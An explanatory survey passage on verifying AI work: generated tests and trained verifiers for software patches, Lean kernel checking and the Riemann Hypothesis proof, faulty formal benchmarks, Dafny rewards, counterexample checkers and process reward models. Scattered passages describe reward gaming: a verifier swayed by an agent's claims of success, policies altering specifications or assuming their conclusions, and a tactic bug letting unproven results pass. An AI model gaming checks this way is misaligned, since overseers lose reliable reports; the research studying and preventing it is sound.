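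For a bug in a large project, the model can explore the code before writing tests. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent that reads a project's existing tests and then writes a script with ten new ones aimed at the reported bug. A good test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, but many of the agent's tests either passed on the old code, and so had not reproduced the bug, or crashed or failed on the correct patch. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests could tell the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones. On a small number of problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", which means they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

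The obvious safeguard is to run every new test on a program known to be right, where it should pass, and on one known to be wrong, where it should fail. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to reject the wrong patches from the audit, and ran 111 of them on the accepted patch. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it. Most of these failures had ordinary causes, such as a wrong import path, but one test asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour.

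Asking another model whether a test works is no substitute for running it. In Rajan's experiments, a model judge said that certain tests blocked wrong patches, but 30 of the 61 verdicts that could be checked by running the tests were wrong. In one configuration, the judge reported that 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks had been repaired, and running the tests confirmed only one. Later attempts did much better by keeping only tests that, when run, rejected the wrong fix and accepted a correct one. They produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B.

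A test can pass this check and still be too strict. The test that requires a function called get_annotation passes on the accepted patch because the project's developers wrote the two together. Checking against a single reference patch filters out broken tests, but catching an overly strict one like this would take a second correct patch that solves the problem differently.

### Trained verifiers for software patches

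Running a real project's tests requires a working copy of the project with the right version of every library. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that preparing 2,438 tasks from 11 projects took about 200 hours of human work. When an agent fixes a new bug for a user, there are also no tests written for that bug yet. Researchers therefore train models to judge a patch without running it.

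Pan and colleagues built an early model of this kind. It reads the issue, the agent's trajectory (every command it ran and the output it received) and the resulting patch, then answers yes or no. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,636 trajectories, half of which passed the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 20.6% of the problems in one attempt. When the verifier chose among 16 attempts, this rose to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 was correct on 42.8% of the problems, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

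Jain and colleagues compared such a model with their test-writing agent on the same 26 attempts per problem. The tests raised the success rate from 34.4% to 43.7%, and the model raised it to 42.8%. Each method had stopped improving well before the 26th attempt. Combining them raised the rate to 51.0%.

The combination works because the two methods fail for different reasons. Tests can't separate patches that pass the same number of them, such as six patches that each pass nine out of ten, while the model gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, and these scores nearly always differ. But the agent's own account of its work can sway the model. On one wrong patch, the model gave most attention to the parts of the trajectory where the agent announced that the fix worked. Without the trajectory, the model's success rate fell to 37.6%. Jain and colleagues read this drop as a sign that the model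 relies on such cues, but a trajectory also contains the output of real commands, which is legitimate evidence.

Their combined method first keeps only the patches that the model scores highest. From these it selects the ones that do best on the project's existing tests, and ranks them by the number of new tests passed plus the model's score. The score is never more than 1, so it essentially just breaks ties. The initial cut by the model adds about a point to the success rate, probably because fewer bad patches remain that toxic tests could push up the ranking. Writing more tests was also a better use of computation than writing more patches. Starting from 16 attempts at the patch, five more attempts raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

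*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) improved the model-based verifier by scaling it up, training on as many as 100,000 trajectories from several agents and four collections of tasks, again labelled by tests. The verifier can read about 256,000 tokens, whereas the previously common limit of 32,000 fits only 12.5% of the trajectories. Choosing among 32 attempts, it raised one Qwen model from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger one from 67.0% to 74.6%. A verifier that relies on generated tests reached only 54.6% and 67.6% on the same attempts. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones.

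| Verifier | Attempts | One attempt | Verifier's choice | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, model | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| Jain and colleagues, tests | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Jain and colleagues, model | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| Jain and colleagues, both | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Shum and colleagues, weaker policy | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | – |
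| Shum and colleagues, stronger policy | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | – |

The gain can be much smaller when the policies are already strong and the attempts are few. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches, one each from three recent models. The chosen patches solved 78.2% of the 500 problems, seven more problems than the best of the three models alone (76.8%). Perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. Since the benchmark's own tests decide what counts as correct, a verifier gets no credit for picking a good patch that overly strict tests reject.

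A verifier can be good at selecting among attempts and still be a poor training reward. Two early verifiers from Shum and colleagues improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but the policy trained with the first improved steadily while the policy trained with the second collapsed. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses the scores of all attempts. The second verifier was generally worse at ranking correct attempts above wrong ones, and its scores did not match the actual chance of success well. The finished SWE-RM worked best in training when its score was added to the result of real tests, which brought the policy to 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

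A successor, *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, June 2026), checks patches without running any code. It trains a 9-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the proposed patch and a correct reference patch, then writes two to four questions, such as which other parts of the project the change might break. Copies of the model search the project's files for answers, and the model then judges the patch. When one correct and one wrong attempt are picked at random from SWE-bench Verified, the model scores the correct one higher 81% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the best earlier trained verifier and 75.9% for GPT-5.4.

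Part of this lead comes from the reference patch, which the verifiers from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym do not use. Dockerless cannot choose among attempts at a bug that is still open, because no reference patch exists yet. It can replace tests in training, where old bugs come with their fixes. Zeng and colleagues trained the same policy with each kind of reward, starting from 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It reached 62.0% with Dockerless and 62.4% with real tests. On SWE-bench Pro, neither reward made much difference: the policy started at 35.3% and ended at 35.2% with Dockerless and 35.7% with tests.

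## Checking formal proofs by machine

A test suite covers only the inputs someone chose, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. If the proof is formal, a computer can check it without an answer key. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one whose every step has been checked against the basic rules of logic. Hales came to formal proofs through his work on the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that referees spent four years on his 1998 proof and ended up "99% sure" of it. Hales then spent more than a decade on a machine-checkable version.

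### How Lean checks a proof

People write formal proofs with software called a proof assistant. Lean is a proof assistant and also a programming language. Here is a very short theorem in it, adapted from one that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, uses in his presentations:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k + 1

theorem isOdd_square (m : Nat) : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
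  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [h]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number m as odd if m = 2k + 1 for some k. The second states that if m is odd, so is m times m. The proof starts after "by" and consists of commands called tactics. The first tactic unpacks the assumption that m is odd, naming the number k and the equation h. The last line gives 2k² + 2k as the number that makes m² odd. It then replaces m with 2k + 1 and uses the "ring" tactic to confirm that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

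Lean translates the tactics into a much longer proof in a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof step by step. In this language a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel works rather like a compiler that checks whether a function returns a value of its declared type.

Only Lean's kernel has to be correct for the check to be reliable. The "ring" tactic may have bugs, and a language model may have written the whole proof, but the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results. It also rejects a proof that has the right idea but skips one step, so a policy learning to write Lean gets no reward for that proof.

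The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 a programmer published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on certain unusual definitions. An independent checker called nanoda did make that check, but a week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

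Running several independently written checkers makes such accidents less likely. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 of them. He also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

### What acceptance certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel doesn't check that statement against the original problem, so it can accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended.

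Mistakes are easy to make because some familiar symbols behave differently in Lean. Natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. The claim that a − b + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3.

A formal statement can also be too easy to prove. An early version of one combinatorics problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so zero counted as a period, the assumption could never hold, and any conclusion could be proved from it.

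Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, he counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might well have assumed that it did.

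### Training on accepted proofs

The simplest way to train a policy with a proof checker is a loop called expert iteration. The policy samples proofs for many formal statements, the checker rejects the faulty ones, and the developers retrain the policy on the rest. The improved policy can then prove some statements it could not prove before, which gives it new training data. The statements need to range from easy to hard, because a policy that cannot prove any of them produces no proofs to train on.

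OpenAI trained a Lean prover this way in 2022. Its language model proposed tactics while a search program explored sequences of them. The prover reached 41.2% on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal problems, mostly from competitions, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system. People had formalised few problems of this kind, which limited the approach.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got around the shortage by using a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from its successes by reinforcement learning. Mistranslations do less harm here than in a benchmark, because the system can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong statement. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants and trained on them before it found a proof.

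At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, for a combined score at the silver-medal level. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. DeepMind published its full account in *Nature* in November 2025.

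Newer provers include DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Mistral's Leanstral 1.5, from July 2026. Developers usually test their own provers on public sets of formal statements, so the reliability of the scores depends on the quality of those statements.

### Faults in the benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five such benchmarks, including miniF2F, in 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total. The audit's automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about arithmetic, such as a division where nothing guarantees that the divisor isn't zero, and many of these are harmless.

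For 398 of the findings, the checkers produced a machine-checkable certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of these (199) concern axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, which a prover can cite without proving them. The versions overlap, so the totals don't give an error rate. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, has 141 certified faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. The real share of faulty statements is probably higher, because these checkers can't compare a formal statement with the original problem.

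Language models can make that comparison, but they raise too many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. The judgement is hard for people too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the formal version of a linear algebra exercise omits a condition the theorem needs, that the space is finite-dimensional. In fact the theorem holds in any dimension, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes.

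Faulty formal statements can raise or lower provers' scores. After the team corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, two provers solved three and two of them, respectively. On ProofNet, many formal statements were weaker than the originals, and repairing them lowered the scores.

Errors can also occur in checking the proof, even when the formal statement is correct. A bug in older versions of Lean let the "apply?" tactic report success without a proof that had passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The bug was outside the kernel, so checking the finished proof separately would have exposed it.

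### The Riemann Hypothesis

The largest test of machine checking so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version.

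There was a recent precedent for checking a proof this long. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and that Buzzard compiled and checked the code himself. But mathematicians had known a proof of Fermat's theorem since the 1990s, and they had no accepted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to compare with Alpöge's.

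A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They applied four tests that Buzzard had published the week before:

1. **Is the statement right?** The formal statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it over a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
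2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported file. They worked from this export because Lean source files can run programs of their own, which could in principle interfere with the checking.

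Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. Breitner had just created con-leche in response to that summer's kernel bugs. Xataka reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the completed ones had found an error. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and got the same result.

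Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge's original note mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he calls that figure a joke and says the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

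The checks certify the proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so they don't show how Anthropic trained Claude or whether rewards from a proof checker played any part. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge didn't say in his announcement which version of Claude he had used.

### Rewards from program verifiers

Programs can have formal proofs too. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes a specification of what the program must guarantee. For a function that searches a list for x, the specification could require that the returned position contains x and that no earlier position does. The verifier breaks the specification into proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver.

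A loop can run any number of times, so the programmer usually has to give the solver an invariant, a fact that stays true from one pass to the next. In a loop that searches for x, the invariant would be that none of the elements examined so far equals x. Language models are much worse at writing such annotations than at writing the code.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used verifiers to train Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The model receives a fixed specification, writes the program and the annotations over up to 20 turns, and can see the verifier's error messages. A reward based only on the final verdict would give most early attempts the same score of zero.

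The team therefore rewards partial proofs. They sort the obligations into categories. If the task requires N_c obligations in category c and the submission fails to prove e_c, the share proved is r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c. The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these shares. When the model writes the code as well as the proof, postconditions (what must be true when the program finishes) have weight 1, and safety conditions, such as staying within the bounds of a list, have weight 0.5. A submission that proves two of three postconditions and every safety condition gets (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.78.

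A policy could cheat by making the task easier. Fixing the counts in advance prevents it from earning credit for trivial obligations that it adds itself. An integrity audit then checks that the specification is unchanged and that the program doesn't simply assume what it was supposed to prove. The penalties and a bonus of 2 for a complete, honest proof give this ranking:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
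| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial attempt | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues write that submitting nothing scores higher than any dishonest attempt, but by their own numbers, altering the specification scores higher than submitting nothing. The policy still does better by making an honest attempt than by doing either.

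On held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the share of tasks with a fully verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the share reached 71.0%, so most of the gain depended on the partial credit. With training to imitate reference proofs, it reached 53.2%. A second model, trained only to write annotations and then frozen, repaired the policy's proofs. Without this model, the share was 88.7%.

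SWE-Proof applies the idea to the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The share of verified programs rose from 56.3% to 100%, but the proofs cover a separate Python model of the behaviour a fix requires, not the project's own code. When the policy also had to write the actual patch, the share of issues whose patch passed the project's tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the tests, given the flaws OpenAI found in the benchmark.

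### Checking counterexamples

One counterexample disproves a general claim, and ordinary code can often check the counterexample. For example, a theorem states that if a prime p divides ab, then p divides a or b. The claim is false without the word "prime", and p = 4 with a = b = 2 is a counterexample. A verifier only has to confirm that 4 divides 2 × 2 but doesn't divide 2.

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) produced 4,707 conjectures, each by removing one condition from a known theorem. For each conjecture, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a small Python program that tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

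Since a language model wrote the verifiers, the team audited the verifiers' decisions on 177 counterexamples proposed by trained models. One author judged each by hand and agreed with 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections, or 97.7% overall. The audit used the test set, where every conjecture had a counterexample that its verifier had accepted. About two thirds of the problems used for reinforcement learning had no such counterexample, so some of those conjectures may be true.

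The team first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate counterexamples, then applied GRPO with the verifiers as the reward. The model's success rate on the test set rose from 30% to 35% after imitation and to 50% after GRPO. But imitation also taught the model to produce a counterexample to everything, so the share of 347 true theorems that it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero.

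GRPO reversed this, raising recognition to 34% with a reward that gave partial credit for each condition met, and to 65% with a simpler reward for violating the conclusion. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit, but the partial-credit reward also penalised answering that no counterexample exists, which could have the same effect. The probe contains only true theorems, so a model that called everything true would score perfectly.

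Under the simpler reward, as the paper defines it, a proposed counterexample that violates the conclusion earns full reward even if it is invalid because it breaks one of the remaining conditions. The model trained with this reward proposed counterexamples that violated the conclusion on 59% of the test problems, but gave valid ones on only 50%.

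## Reward models that score a whole solution or each step

A trained reward model can score solutions without an answer key, tests or a formal statement. The quality of its scores depends largely on the training labels, which can apply to the whole solution or to each step.

### Outcome reward models

Developers train an outcome reward model much as Cobbe and colleagues trained their 2021 verifier, on sampled solutions with the label 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward model is usually a language model in which a layer that outputs one number, r, replaces the layer that predicts the next token. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all solutions:

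loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here y is the label and r lies between 0 and 1. If r is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a correct solution and 2.30 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes give the largest losses. A model that minimises this loss estimates the probability that the final answer is correct.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) train an outcome reward model to predict, after every token, whether the whole solution is correct. They use the prediction at the last token as the score. Every token in a solution has the same label, including those before the first mistake, so the label doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong.

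### Cutting a solution into steps

A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Its loss is the same formula, summed over the steps.

Developers first have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to write one step per line. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split solutions at blank lines. But some policies use blank lines to separate many small fragments, while others put several deductions in one paragraph. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore removed all line breaks and had a language model insert new ones between logically complete steps. The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists methods that merge neighbouring steps or divide solutions according to a model's confidence.

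Steps after a mistake are hard to label. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct. Most teams therefore use labels only up to the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training task as predicting where that step is. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Uesato, Kushman and colleagues instead labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect.

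### From step scores to one score

Choosing among finished solutions requires one number for each. The common options are the product of the step scores, the lowest score and the last score, and they can disagree:

| Rule | Solution A: 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | Solution B: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.31 | 0.41 | B |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.8 | B |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |

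Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. However, small errors in the scores accumulate in long solutions. A solution with ten correct steps, each scored 0.95, gets only 0.60.

The right way to combine the step scores depends on what they mean. If the model learned from human judgements of each step, the 0.4 in solution A indicates a probable mistake, and a high score for the next step doesn't change that. If the model learned to predict the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, 0.4 followed by 0.9 means that the solution went through a doubtful stage and recovered. The last score then already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying the scores would count the same doubt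 several times. When Zhang and colleagues used reward models to choose among eight solutions, the last score worked best for models that predict eventual success, and the product or minimum worked best for models trained on judgements of the steps.

### Where step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label each step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and positive if it was correct and brought the solution closer. The annotators had the final answer but no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. It includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so the team evaluated its models on the other 500, now known as MATH-500.

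Labelling an obviously wrong solution teaches the reward model little, so the team mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. In a simulation, labels on solutions selected in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones. Because annotators could make mistakes, they had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions to qualify for most of the work.

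Math-Shepherd (2024) labels each step by sampling instead of using annotators. A policy samples N continuations of the solution from a given step, and a program counts the K continuations that reach the reference answer. The soft label for the step is K/N. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), uses binary search to find the first error. It samples completions from the middle of the solution, then searches the second half if any completion reaches the correct answer, or the first half if none does. For a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, this takes four rounds of sampling instead of up to fifteen.

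Both methods assume that a policy can reach the right answer from a correct step but not from a wrong one. When this assumption fails, many steps can get the wrong label. Suppose a step gets the label "correct" if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If a problem is so hard that the policy succeeds in only 20% of its continuations from a correct step, all eight fail with probability 0.8^8, so about 17 of every 100 correct steps get the label "wrong". If the policy recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, by noticing the mistake or by luck, at least one of the eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^8, so about 57 of every 100 wrong steps get the label "correct".

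Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem. With 16, only about 3 of 100 correct steps get the wrong label, but 81 of 100 wrong steps do too, and Youden's index for the labels falls from 0.26 to 0.16. Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule, but they still depend on the problem's difficulty as well as the step's correctness. The correct step above would get 0.2 on average, while a wrong step in an easy problem might get 0.5 because the policy often recovers from it.

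*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels produced with seven policies against the human labels on part of PRM800K. Depending on the policy, the hard labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A 32-billion-parameter policy gave slightly lower agreement than a 1.5-billion-parameter policy specialised in mathematics (63.1% compared with 66.5%), possibly because stronger policies recover from more mistakes.

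A language model can also judge the steps by reading them, which avoids depending on what happens later but introduces the judge's own errors. Zhang and colleagues combine judging with sampling and keep a solution for training only if both methods place the first error at the same step, which leaves about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this subset located errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

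### Scoring progress

The chance of success after a step depends mostly on what came before it. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and after each of four steps the chance is 70%, 65%, 15% and 15%. The fourth step did no harm, but a model that predicts eventual success would score it 0.15. Scoring by progress uses the change instead:

progress of step t = q_t − q_(t−1)

where q_t is the chance of success after step t. The four steps then score +0.20, −0.05, −0.50 and 0, so the blame falls on the third.

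The changes in the chance of success from step to step add up to the final chance minus the initial one. Ranking finished solutions to the same problem by total progress therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their final chance of success. Progress is more useful in training, where it indicates which steps to encourage, and in search, where it indicates which unfinished solution has just improved.

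Setlur and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Process Advantage Verifiers, in 2024. According to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), the verifiers' reward combines the current policy's chance of success with the progress that a separate reference policy would make. The choice of reference policy matters because one that can always solve the problem from any point, or never solves it, has the same chance of success before and after the bad third step.

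Progress is also hard to measure because it is the difference between two estimates. If both chances are near 50% and each estimate comes from eight continuations, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25. The drop of 0.50 would usually be noticeable, but the drop of 0.05 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process labels, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They trained one policy on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another on solutions written by people. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the two policies gave wrong answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with the right answer, annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the first policy and 11.4% of those from the second.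 Some of these faults were in the wording, as in one solution that had correct arithmetic but said a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The team then used reward models to choose among the imitating policy's samples. The rate of wrong answers fell to 14.8% with an outcome reward model and 14.1% with a process reward model. The share of right answers with a faulty step fell to 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, a difference well within the disagreement between raters.

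The outcome model's predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in domains outside mathematics, where bad reasoning more often leads to a result that passes.

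Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with models based on GPT-4 and the harder MATH problems. Their process reward model chose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. It clearly beat a majority vote and an outcome reward model, which was only slightly better than the vote, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%.

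However, the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. For a fairer test, the team trained three smaller reward models on the same set of solutions. The large process model replaced the human annotators, labelling each step for one model and each whole solution for another, while the third was trained on a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model also beat the answer check, because the check accepts right answers reached through faulty reasoning. Part of the advantage of step labels over ordinary outcome labels therefore comes from cleaner labels, and the rest from showing where the mistake is.

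Lightman and colleagues think this also explains the earlier tie. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and in the newer experiments a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. However, Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the policy.

### Finding the first wrong step

Both comparisons judged reward models mainly by whether the chosen solution had the right final answer. ProcessBench directly tests whether a model can find mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models, and the model being tested must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. At least three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts. It discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts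 agreed.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. A model that approves every solution scores 0. On the hardest problems, a reward model from the Math-Shepherd project located 14.2% of the errors and approved 73.0% of the correct solutions, for an F1 score of 23.8.

Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The last two benchmarks consist of much harder competition problems. These solutions come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Still, a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is harder.

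Zhang and colleagues, from the same group at Alibaba, used ProcessBench to compare the sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind and also had it choose among eight solutions on seven other benchmarks:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
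| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, despite being the fewest, but they gave no advantage in choosing solutions. A plain majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four models. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-n counts only final answers, so a reward model gains nothing by rejecting a right answer with faulty reasoning, and scores lower if it picks a wrong answer instead. They also found that, in more than 40% of solutions, several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the last step. That step usually states the answer, so those models were largely working as outcome models.

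With more data and the filter described above, the team's own 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 73.5 and chose a right answer 67.6% of the time. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3 and 69.3%. An outcome reward model of that size chose a right answer almost as often (68.9%), though it was trained on different data. It was poor at locating errors, scoring only 38.9 on ProcessBench when the team applied it to partial solutions.

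General language models can do the same job when prompted to check a solution step by step. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, well above any of these reward models.

### Work from 2026

Newer work has focused on getting better labels without human annotators. Xie and colleagues use a language model to look for continuations that reach the right answer only by correcting the step being labeled, and count these as failures. They then train a reward model, replace any label that differs too much from its prediction, and repeat the process several times.

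Making the labels much cleaner raised the model's average F1 score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 57.4. When choosing among eight solutions, the model trained on the cleaner labels was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the model trained on the original labels. This was barely better than a majority vote, which was right 75.8% of the time.

People or strong judges still provide the best labels for finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method scores 9.2% higher on ProcessBench than a standard process reward model trained on the same data. It also reports that the 2025 model from Zhang and colleagues, trained with far more step labels, remains the strongest overall. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly in the same comparison.

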